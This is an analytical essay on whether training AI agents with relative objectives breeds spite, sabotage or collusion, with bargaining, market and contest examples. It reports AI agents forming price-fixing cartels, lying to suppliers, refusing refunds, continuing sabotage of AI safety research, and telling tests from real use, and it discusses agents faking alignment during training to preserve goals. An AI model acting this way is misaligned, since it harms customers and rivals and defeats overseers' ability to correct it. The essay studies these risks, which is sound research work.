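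It's also unclear how far the effect spread. In Anthropic's automated audit, which ran about 2,600 investigations per model, Opus 4.8 took fewer worrying actions on its own initiative than Opus 4.7, the model with the harmful business training. That training might have done damage outside business, but Anthropic presumably changed other things between the two models as well. But the UK AI Security Institute tested whether the models would sabotage AI safety research and found them broadly similar. When the institute started an act of sabotage on the model's behalf, Opus 4.7 never continued it, and Opus 4.8 did so 1% of the time. Opus 4.7 was therefore no worse in this very different setting, although both models could often tell the institute's tests from real use.

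Claude Fable 5, which followed in June 2026, behaved worse still. In Andon Labs' other internal business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to form cartels, a gap this large would occur about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude, but its rate of collusion per email was also more than double that of Opus 4.8. It told a supplier about a lower offer from a competing distributor that didn't exist.

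These tests can't show whether Anthropic had restored some of the old training or whether Fable 5 picked up the behaviour in another way. Later models have varied just as much. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part, but it still lied to suppliers and refused refunds. Such misconduct doesn't seem to be a fixed feature of one company's models. It is also an imperfect measure of spite, since a cartel benefits the rivals who join it.

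### Whether later training would remove it

Anthropic dropped the harmful training when it trained Opus 4.8. It did not give the model that training and then try to correct it, so we can't tell from the improvement whether a preference for harm would survive later training.

Macé and colleagues think an agent's preferences are likely to last longer than other parts of its behaviour, because agents will generally act to preserve them. They think that whether developers could influence those preferences depends on how much the order of training affects an agent's final goals. They take this idea from Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher.

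If the order of training matters a great deal, an agent first develops various aims that help it get reward, and some of these later become a stable goal. Once the agent understands how training works, it may keep earning high rewards only to prevent training from changing that goal. Suppose seller A is first rewarded for its lead over B and comes to want B to fail. The developer then switches to rewarding A for its own earnings. If A understands what is happening, it stops sabotaging B for the rest of training, and the developer concludes that the new reward has worked. A could resume the sabotage once it was running a real shop.

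If the order of training hardly matters, the outcome depends on which behaviour the training as a whole rewards and what kinds of goal the network tends to learn. Competitive training would then be no worse early than late, and enough training on ordinary earnings might remove its effects. Macé and colleagues think less adversarial training could still help, because an agent that adopts the training objective as its own might become spiteful if that objective was to outscore everyone else.

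There are good reasons to doubt both accounts. The first requires the developer to predict which aims an agent will pick up early and how they will combine into a final goal, and researchers can't yet do this reliably. Macé and colleagues accept that their work on spite would be pointless if early aims had no predictable effect on final ones. The second requires that the agent's goal extend to new situations as the developer intends, and that the network have no tendency to learn some other goal and conceal it.

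An experiment could at least show whether the order of training affects a model's willingness to harm rivals. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same competitive and ordinary tasks in opposite orders, then offer each the same chance to harm a rival at a loss to itself. A difference in behavior would show that it does, but similar behavior would be harder to interpret, because both copies might have learned to avoid harm whenever someone could be watching.

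A harmful disposition can last without being concealed, because later training may never include a situation that brings it out. Similarly, agents that always cooperate with each other never face a defector, so their training doesn't test how harshly they would punish one.

### Whether spite makes conflict likelier

In the earlier bargaining example, two agents divide a pie of 100 or fight at a loss of 10 each. If training left each agent with a spite weight of 0.1, meaning that it subtracts 0.1 times the other's payoff from its own, the range of deals that both prefer to fighting would shrink from 20 to about 16. They could each overrate their chance of winning by 5 percentage points and still find a deal. With the same overconfidence, they would be certain to fight only if the spite weight were above one third. Weak spite therefore adds little to the risk of a fight, so an experiment that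 found spite would need to estimate its strength.

A reputation for spite could even prevent some fights by making others give way, though Macé and colleagues doubt that other agents would respond to it much.

Vengeful agents are harder to fit into the formula, because their α depends on what they think the other side has done. Two of them could deal with each other peacefully for years and then fight over a misunderstanding. The agents in Anthropic's codebase experiment mistook the effects of conflicting instructions for deliberate obstruction. A vengeful agent would have seen that obstruction as a wrong to punish.

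Spite directed at a particular group could also stop agents from joining forces. Macé and colleagues suggest that spiteful AIs with otherwise good aims might fail to form the alliances needed to deter a dangerous one. A sufficiently spiteful agent might also hurt others when there is nothing to bargain over, simply because it values the harm.

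## The case for relative objectives, and the alternatives to them

Relative objectives are useful in training, evaluation and some markets. A developer worried about spite could stop rewarding agents for beating one another, but every alternative loses some of those benefits.

### Opponents that improve with the agent

An agent learns little from a task that it always fails or always passes. A beginner with an Elo rating of 1000 that trains against a fixed program rated 2000 should win about one game in 317, so almost every game ends the same way whatever the beginner tries. In self-play, the agent plays against a copy of itself, so it wins about half its games at every stage, and nobody has to build a series of harder opponents.

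In a 2019 experiment, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed that agents competing at hide-and-seek can learn to use objects without any direct reward for doing so. The hiders earned a point when none of them was in view and lost one otherwise, and the seekers' reward was the opposite. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes, the seekers responded by using ramps to climb over the walls, and the hiders then learned to take the ramps away first.

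Training against an opponent also requires the opponent to keep resisting. When Pong agents were penalized equally for their own misses and their opponent's, they sometimes passed the ball back and forth almost indefinitely. In Roller Champions, two teams that weren't penalized for conceding could collect more reward by helping each other score. In a zero-sum game, neither side can gain by making things easy for the other, so both continue to face a challenging opponent.

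In self-play, an agent can improve against its current opponent while forgetting how to beat an earlier one. A rock-paper-scissors player that starts with rock could learn paper, then scissors, then rock again, beating its previous strategy each time without getting any better overall. Partly for this reason, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar played some of their games against older copies of themselves.

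Comparing agents also removes the effect of luck they all share, as GRPO's group baseline does with the difficulty of a question. Luck complicates evaluation too. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which language-model agents haggled over fruit and negotiated alliances under randomly varied settings. The organisers ranked the agents by Elo, reasoning that raw scores were not comparable. For example, two merchants who each earn 3 haven't done equally well if one faced a buyer willing to pay 10 and the other a buyer willing to pay 5.

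### Opposed rewards as a safety check

Sometimes a developer wants one agent to interfere with another by lowering its result. In debate, a safety method that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two copies of a model argue for different answers and a judge rewards the more convincing one. Suppose each debater knows of an error in the other's argument that the judge would miss, and exposing it would lower the other's mark from 8 to 4. A debater rewarded only for its own mark gains nothing by exposing the error, but one rewarded for its own mark minus the other's gains 4, so it has a reason to point out what the judge needs to know.

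This works only if the judge can tell a real error from an invented one. In the Hunger Game Debate, competing agents made far more exaggerated claims about research proposals and essays than about search questions, which had checkable answers.

Macé and colleagues suggest replacing zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same abilities without selecting for spite, except where this would interfere with adversarial safety methods such as debate. They also suggest searching adversarially for situations that provoke conflict and penalising any spiteful behaviour found. The search program's goal would be opposed to the agent's, because the program would succeed whenever the agent failed. The program would also need to reliably distinguish spite from the punishment of uncooperative behaviour, which developers sometimes want.

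### Two sellers and their customers

Relative objectives can also stop agents from colluding. Suppose two sellers have no costs and choose how much to sell, q1 and q2, and the market price is 12 − q1 − q2. If they collude, they earn the most by selling 6 units in total at a price of 6, which gives them 18 each.

A seller that maximises its own profit, q1(12 − q1 − q2), does best to sell half of 12 − q2. When both do this, each sells 4 and earns 16. A seller that maximises the difference between the two profits has a score of

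(q1 − q2)(12 − q1 − q2) = (12q1 − q1²) − (12q2 − q2²)

Only the first bracket depends on the seller's own output, and it is largest at q1 = 6, so the seller sells 6 whatever the other seller does. The other seller does the same, so the price falls to zero, the cost of production here, and neither earns anything.

In general, each seller sells 12/(3 − α). The table includes the customers' gain, which is what they would have been willing to pay minus what they do pay.

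| What each seller maximises | Output of each | Price | Each seller earns | Customers gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint profit (α = −1) | 3 | 6 | 18 | 18 | 54 |
| Own profit (α = 0) | 4 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Own profit minus half the rival's (α = 0.5) | 4.8 | 2.4 | 11.5 | 46.1 | 69.1 |
| Difference in profits (α = 1) | 6 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 72 |

When the sellers switch from maximising their own profit to maximising the difference between their profit and their rival's, their owners lose 32 in total and their customers gain 40. The same objective led the two sabotaging sellers to destroy each other's earnings, but here it raises total welfare because sellers in this market can hurt a rival only by selling more.

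The relative objective also makes a cartel hard to sustain. Suppose the sellers have agreed to sell 3 each, and A sells 6 instead. The price falls to 3, so A still earns 18, but B's earnings fall from 18 to 9. A seller that maximizes profit gains nothing from this move, while one that maximizes its lead over B gains 9.

A profit-seeker could cheat in a milder way, by selling 4.5 and earning 20.25. But if B responds by selling 4 from then on, A gains 2.25 once and loses 2 in every later round. This threat deters A if A values each round's profit at 53% or more of the previous round's. With α = 0.5 the threshold rises to 61%, so a moderate weight on the rival's profit makes collusion only slightly harder. With α = 1 the threat does not deter A at all, because A's score is 0 both in the cartel and after it collapses.

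Owners would be unlikely to have both agents maximise the difference in profits, but each has a reason to choose that objective for their own agent if the other owner does not. If A maximises the difference and B maximises its own profit, A sells 6 and B sells 3. A's owner then earns 18 instead of 16, while B's earns 9. If B's owner also chooses the difference, both earn nothing. This is a game of Chicken, which Macé and colleagues suggest removing from training.

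### Copying the most successful firm

A market can reach the same outcome without any firm having a relative objective, because firms that copy the highest earner keep raising output until the price falls to cost. *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Vega-Redondo, 1997) proved that they settle at that price in the long run, even if they occasionally experiment at random.

In the market above, two sellers that have reached 6 units each earn nothing. If one cut back to 5 units, it would earn 5 and its rival would earn 6, so nobody would imitate the cut.

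The proof assumes that all firms have the same costs, and *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior* (Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues, 2010) showed that it fails if costs differ even slightly. Suppose B pays 0.5 for each unit and A pays nothing. If A cuts its output from 6 to 5, it earns 5 and B earns only 3, so B now copies the cut and the price rises. In theory, the market then spends some of its time at every outcome in which the firms sell equal amounts. But in the paper's experiments, the competitive price still predicted the market outcome well. The result is therefore more reliable in practice than its proof suggests, at least in markets like those tested.

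Imitation benefits customers when it lowers prices, but it also reduces rivals' profits where there are no customers to benefit. Schipper (2001), in *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, extended the theorem to other games, including the use of common resources and contests in which rivals spend money to win a prize. Suppose two boats share a lake, and a day's catch, after paying for fuel, is worth 12 minus the total number of days the boats spend fishing. As in the example of the two sellers, boats that maximise their own earnings fish for 4 days each and earn 16, while boats that maximise their lead, or copy the more successful one, fish for 6 days each and earn nothing. A relative objective helps the public only when someone else gains what the rivals lose, and if fish sells at a fixed price, customers gain none of the 32 that the two boats lose in total.

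### Anthropic's pricing game

Agents that maximise their own profit can collude quickly. In Anthropic's 2026 experiments, three to eight agents bought the same goods at the same wholesale price of 10 and competed on price, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel to talk in, one pointed out in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices.

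Anthropic reports that the agents still colluded after it removed every direct means of communication, matching one another's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings. Matching prices are weak evidence of collusion by themselves, since sellers who compete as hard as possible also end up at one price. Anthropic doesn't report how far that price stayed above 10, which matters more. The agreements in the private channel are much clearer evidence.

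Anthropic attributes the collusion to similarity, since agents built on the same model tend to act alike and can stop competing with each other. In theory, relative rewards would counteract this. Suppose three agents share 90 customers equally at a price of 15, and each customer costs 10 to serve. Each agent earns 150. If one cuts its price to 14.90 and takes every customer, it earns 441 and the others earn nothing. An agent rewarded for its own profit may still not cut its price, for fear of a price war in which everyone earns nothing. But an agent rewarded only for its lead over the others loses nothing in such a war, because its lead was already zero when they shared the customers equally.

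Anthropic didn't run the game with a relative objective, so nobody knows whether one would have prevented the collusion. The Vending-Bench Arena gives some reason to doubt it, because several models formed cartels there even though the contest had a winner. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a price floor and then undercut it. In some rounds, however, the instructions were only to achieve a high balance, so the Arena isn't a clean test of relative objectives. An instruction to win is also weaker than a reward for winning, and a model that has learned a habit of coordinating may not drop it because of one sentence in a prompt.

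### What each alternative gives up

Macé and colleagues suggest that when candidate models interact in training, developers should select them by absolute rather than relative performance. When seller A sabotaged seller B, A earned 9 and B earned 7, so a developer who selected the higher earner would keep the saboteur. A developer who instead kept every seller that earned at least 9.5 would discard A, and would keep both sellers in any pair that didn't sabotage each other.

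However, this developer also discards B, which did nothing wrong. The developer must also set the standard at the right level. In a bad year no seller may reach 9.5, and after enough training every seller may, so the standard would no longer separate good agents from better ones. Agents also still have a reason to gamble, since one that needs 4 more points to pass has as much reason to try a long shot as one that is 4 points behind a rival.

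Lowering α reduces the rivalry without removing it. In Roller Champions, agents trained with half the usual penalty for conceding both attacked and defended well. But agents with a low α will still harm rivals when doing so takes little away from their own reward.

Developers can also make α negative, so that agents gain when others do well. Macé and colleagues list this as a way to offset rewards for spite. Among competing sellers, however, setting α = −1 creates a cartel. Anderson describes a related danger in fully cooperative training. He says OpenAI believes that training agents to work as subagents was an important reason they deferred to other agents in the Hugging Face incident. An agent that readily drops its own task for the group's is easier to draw into large-scale collusion.

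A developer can isolate the attempts it compares so that agents cannot harm one another's work. This has almost no downside when the attempts are separate answers to a mathematics question, but it has a larger one when agents could help one another. Anthropic gave 45 copies of Mythos Preview a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They found 266 flaws while generating 27 million tokens, whereas agents working alone on assigned parts of the code found 21 while generating 6.5 million.

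About half of the group's discoveries were outside the parts assigned to the lone agents. Within those parts, the group and the lone agents seemed about equally efficient, so much of the group's advantage may have come from being able to choose where to look. Developers can keep the benefits of teamwork by isolating whole teams from one another and giving each team a single reward.

An agent gains less from harming one rival when the population is larger, as long as the developer compares each agent with all the others. But larger populations take more computing power, and copies of one model may not behave like many independent agents. When Anthropic started 30 agents on a shared project at the same time, 18 chose the same name for their branch of the code. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's agents settled on the same strategy and all defected together. If one copy finds a way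 to damage something the whole population needs, the others may well find it too.

An owner who can't change an agent's training can still change its instructions. An agent told to "reach $8,000 by December" has no reason to attack a rival once it has the money, whereas "finish first" gives it a reason for as long as the rival is close. With a fixed target, the owner gives up whatever the agent might have earned beyond $8,000. A target that is too high may also tempt the agent to cheat customers.

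Targets must also be compatible. The agents in Anthropic's codebase experiment each had a clear target that mentioned no rival, but they sabotaged one another because only one of them could succeed. Anthropic observes that instructions have unstated limits, such as the size and budget implied by a request to buy shoes, and that agents may pursue the literal request at the expense of those limits. An owner can at least state the relevant limit by telling the agent to stop and ask if its work conflicts with someone else's.

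### How contests rank cooperation

Another option is to select agents by their results with varied, unfamiliar partners, so that an agent can't succeed just by working well with its own copies. Researchers have tried this in two contests and ranked the entrants in both.

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 contest in which teams submitted agents for four video games where players can do well together but are tempted to free-ride or fight. In each test, the organisers mixed a team's agents with bots that the team had never seen. The team's agents were the majority in some tests and had to fit into a group made up mostly of bots in others. The organisers ranked each team by its own agents' average return over 51 hidden scenarios. Of the 23 teams in the final, 8 beat the best existing method.

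Agents from many of the high-ranking teams treated the bots badly. In a game about claiming territory, two agents from one team killed the only outsider and then divided the land peacefully between themselves. In another game, players had to clean a river so that apples would grow. One team's agents lined up to identify one another, got the bots to start cleaning, and then ate apples while the bots worked.

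The top-ranked entry consisted of hand-written rules. In the territory game, its agents opened with a fixed sequence of moves and treated any neighbour that didn't perform it as an outsider. The Southampton team did nearly the same in the prisoner's dilemma twenty years earlier. Trivedi and colleagues found that such hand-written agents exploited the difference between teammates and bots more than agents trained by reinforcement learning did.

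The agents killed bots because the bots' results didn't count toward the team's average. Suppose the territory is worth 9. If two agents share it with one bot, each gets 3, and if they kill the bot, each gets 4.5. Killing the bot therefore raises the team's average by half, even if the team isn't compared with any other. The rank objective doesn't explain the killing, because agents from different teams never met, so no team could rise in the ranking by harming another team's agents.

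The bots' average return would have revealed this, since it falls from 3 to 0, but the total return of all players would not, because it is 9 either way. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that using several measures of welfare would have done more to prevent antisocial behaviour, and that future contests should look at the effect on the other players.

Their successor, the Concordia contest of 2024, used language-model agents. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest* page, the organisers planned to rank entrants by average returns, but Smith and colleagues report Elo ratings as the main measure. All 25 teams used the same small model, Gemma 2, so they competed only on the instructions and code around it. The organisers designed most scenarios so that an agent could do well only by finding gains for both sides.

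Whether an Elo table of such agents rewards exploitation depends on what counts as a win. Suppose two merchants can make a deal worth 4 in total.

| Outcome | A's earnings | B's earnings | Result if A is compared with B | Result if A is compared with another agent that earned 1.5 in the same position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0 | 0 | Draw | Loss |
| Even split | 2 | 2 | Draw | Win |
| Hard bargain by A | 3 | 1 | Win | Win |
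| Generous deal by A | 1 | 3 | Loss | Loss |

If Elo compares the two merchants, A and B, with each other, an even split is worth no more to A than walking away, so A should bargain hard or refuse. If it compares A with agents that bargained separately with the same partner, A needs a deal and can't gain by lowering the other agents' scores, but it still has no reason to care what B gets. Ranking agents by the merchants' combined earnings would remove the incentive to exploit, but an agent that gave everything away would rank as a perfect bargainer.

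The first stage of the Concordia contest seems to have used the safer comparison, because entrants played with the organisers' bots and not with one another. In the final, the best entrants served as partners in each other's tests. A finalist could have improved its place by being a bad partner when only the other's score counted, but it would have had to distinguish those tests from the ones where its own score counted. Smith and colleagues don't report any agent trying this.

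The order changed considerably in the final. The entry that led the first stage with a rating of 1588 came last of six with 1433, behind a simple baseline agent that had ranked 16th in the first stage. The entry that had placed fourth with 1564 won the final with 1561. Based on these ratings, the winner's expected score against the first-stage leader rose from slightly under 50% in the first stage to about 68% in the final. Success with one set of partners was a poor guide to success with another, which is a good reason to vary the partners.

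The ranking method also affected the results. Three voting rules placed the former leader fourth in the final rather than last. One of them, Ranked Pairs, had placed the eventual winner eighth in the first stage, which would have kept it out of the final. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that Elo is unstable when agents are close in strength.

The organisers also had an absolute measure. They rescaled each raw score between the lowest and highest scores the scenario allowed, which gave an average of 0.43 out of 1. The order by this measure was close to the Elo order, so the organisers probably could have ranked the agents without comparing them with each other. The rescaled scores also show that most agents scored below the midpoint of the possible range, which Elo ratings cannot show.

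### Whether less rivalrous agents are easier to exploit

Developers who make their agents less rivalrous may worry that other agents will take advantage. In the market with two sellers, B earned 16 when both maximised their own profit and 9 when A switched to maximising its lead over B. If B switched too, both would earn nothing. Rivalry helps B only if A's owner expects it beforehand and decides not to make A aggressive.

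Macé and colleagues consider this objection in terms of spite. An AI that shares human values and seems less spiteful may get worse offers from misaligned competitors. They expect the effect to be small, mainly because they doubt that competitors would notice or respond to the change.

The earlier bargaining example shows when this reply works. Two agents either divide a pie of 100 or fight for it with even odds, each losing 10 if they fight. Agent 1 accepts 40 if its objective is absolute and insists on 50 if it is fully relative. Agent 2 has an absolute objective and makes the only offer. An offer of 50 leaves it 50. An offer of 40 leaves it 60 if agent 1 accepts and an expected 40 from fighting if agent 1 refuses. So agent 2 should offer 40 only if it thinks agent 1 is more likely than not to accept.

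If the developer makes agent 1 less rivalrous and agent 2 doesn't notice, agent 1 still gets 50. If agent 2 was already offering 40, agent 1's owner loses nothing from the change, because a fight would also have brought in 40 on average. The owner loses only when the change moves agent 2's estimate past one half, which lowers the offer from 50 to 40.

So the reply assumes that opponents can't find out. This is plausible for one private change to one system. It is much less plausible for a commercial model that deals with thousands of counterparties, who can share information and learn what it accepts, or for a developer that announces it has stopped competitive training. The assumption would fail completely if agents could inspect one another's code.

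The same assumption also weakens part of the case against competitive training, since spite that opponents can't detect is useless as a commitment.

Macé and colleagues also reply that their proposals matter most if alignment fails. In that case the less spiteful AI is misaligned too, and people have little reason to mind if it gets a bad deal. That may hold for conflicts between powerful misaligned systems, but it doesn't apply to a shopkeeper, who loses profit when their selling agent accepts a bad deal.

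Fraudsters, like the wholesalers who took so much money from Claude Opus 4.8, can also exploit an agent without knowing anything about its preferences. An agent can protect itself from fraud by being suspicious, which doesn't require wanting anyone else to do badly.

Developers can probably teach models to be suspicious with an absolute objective. Anthropic tested models on decisions, such as choosing between two routes, in which they had to rely on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the model could catch it only by noticing that its reports contradicted the others. The score counted correct decisions, so the model didn't have to beat a rival. At higher lying rates, Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

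Making agents distrust every unfamiliar claim would protect them from fraudsters, but it would also make them worse at group decisions that depend on trust. In another Anthropic test, four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong one, and they could find the right one only by believing a colleague who knew something the rest didn't. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models between 17% and 36%. A single agent given all the facts nearly always chose correctly.
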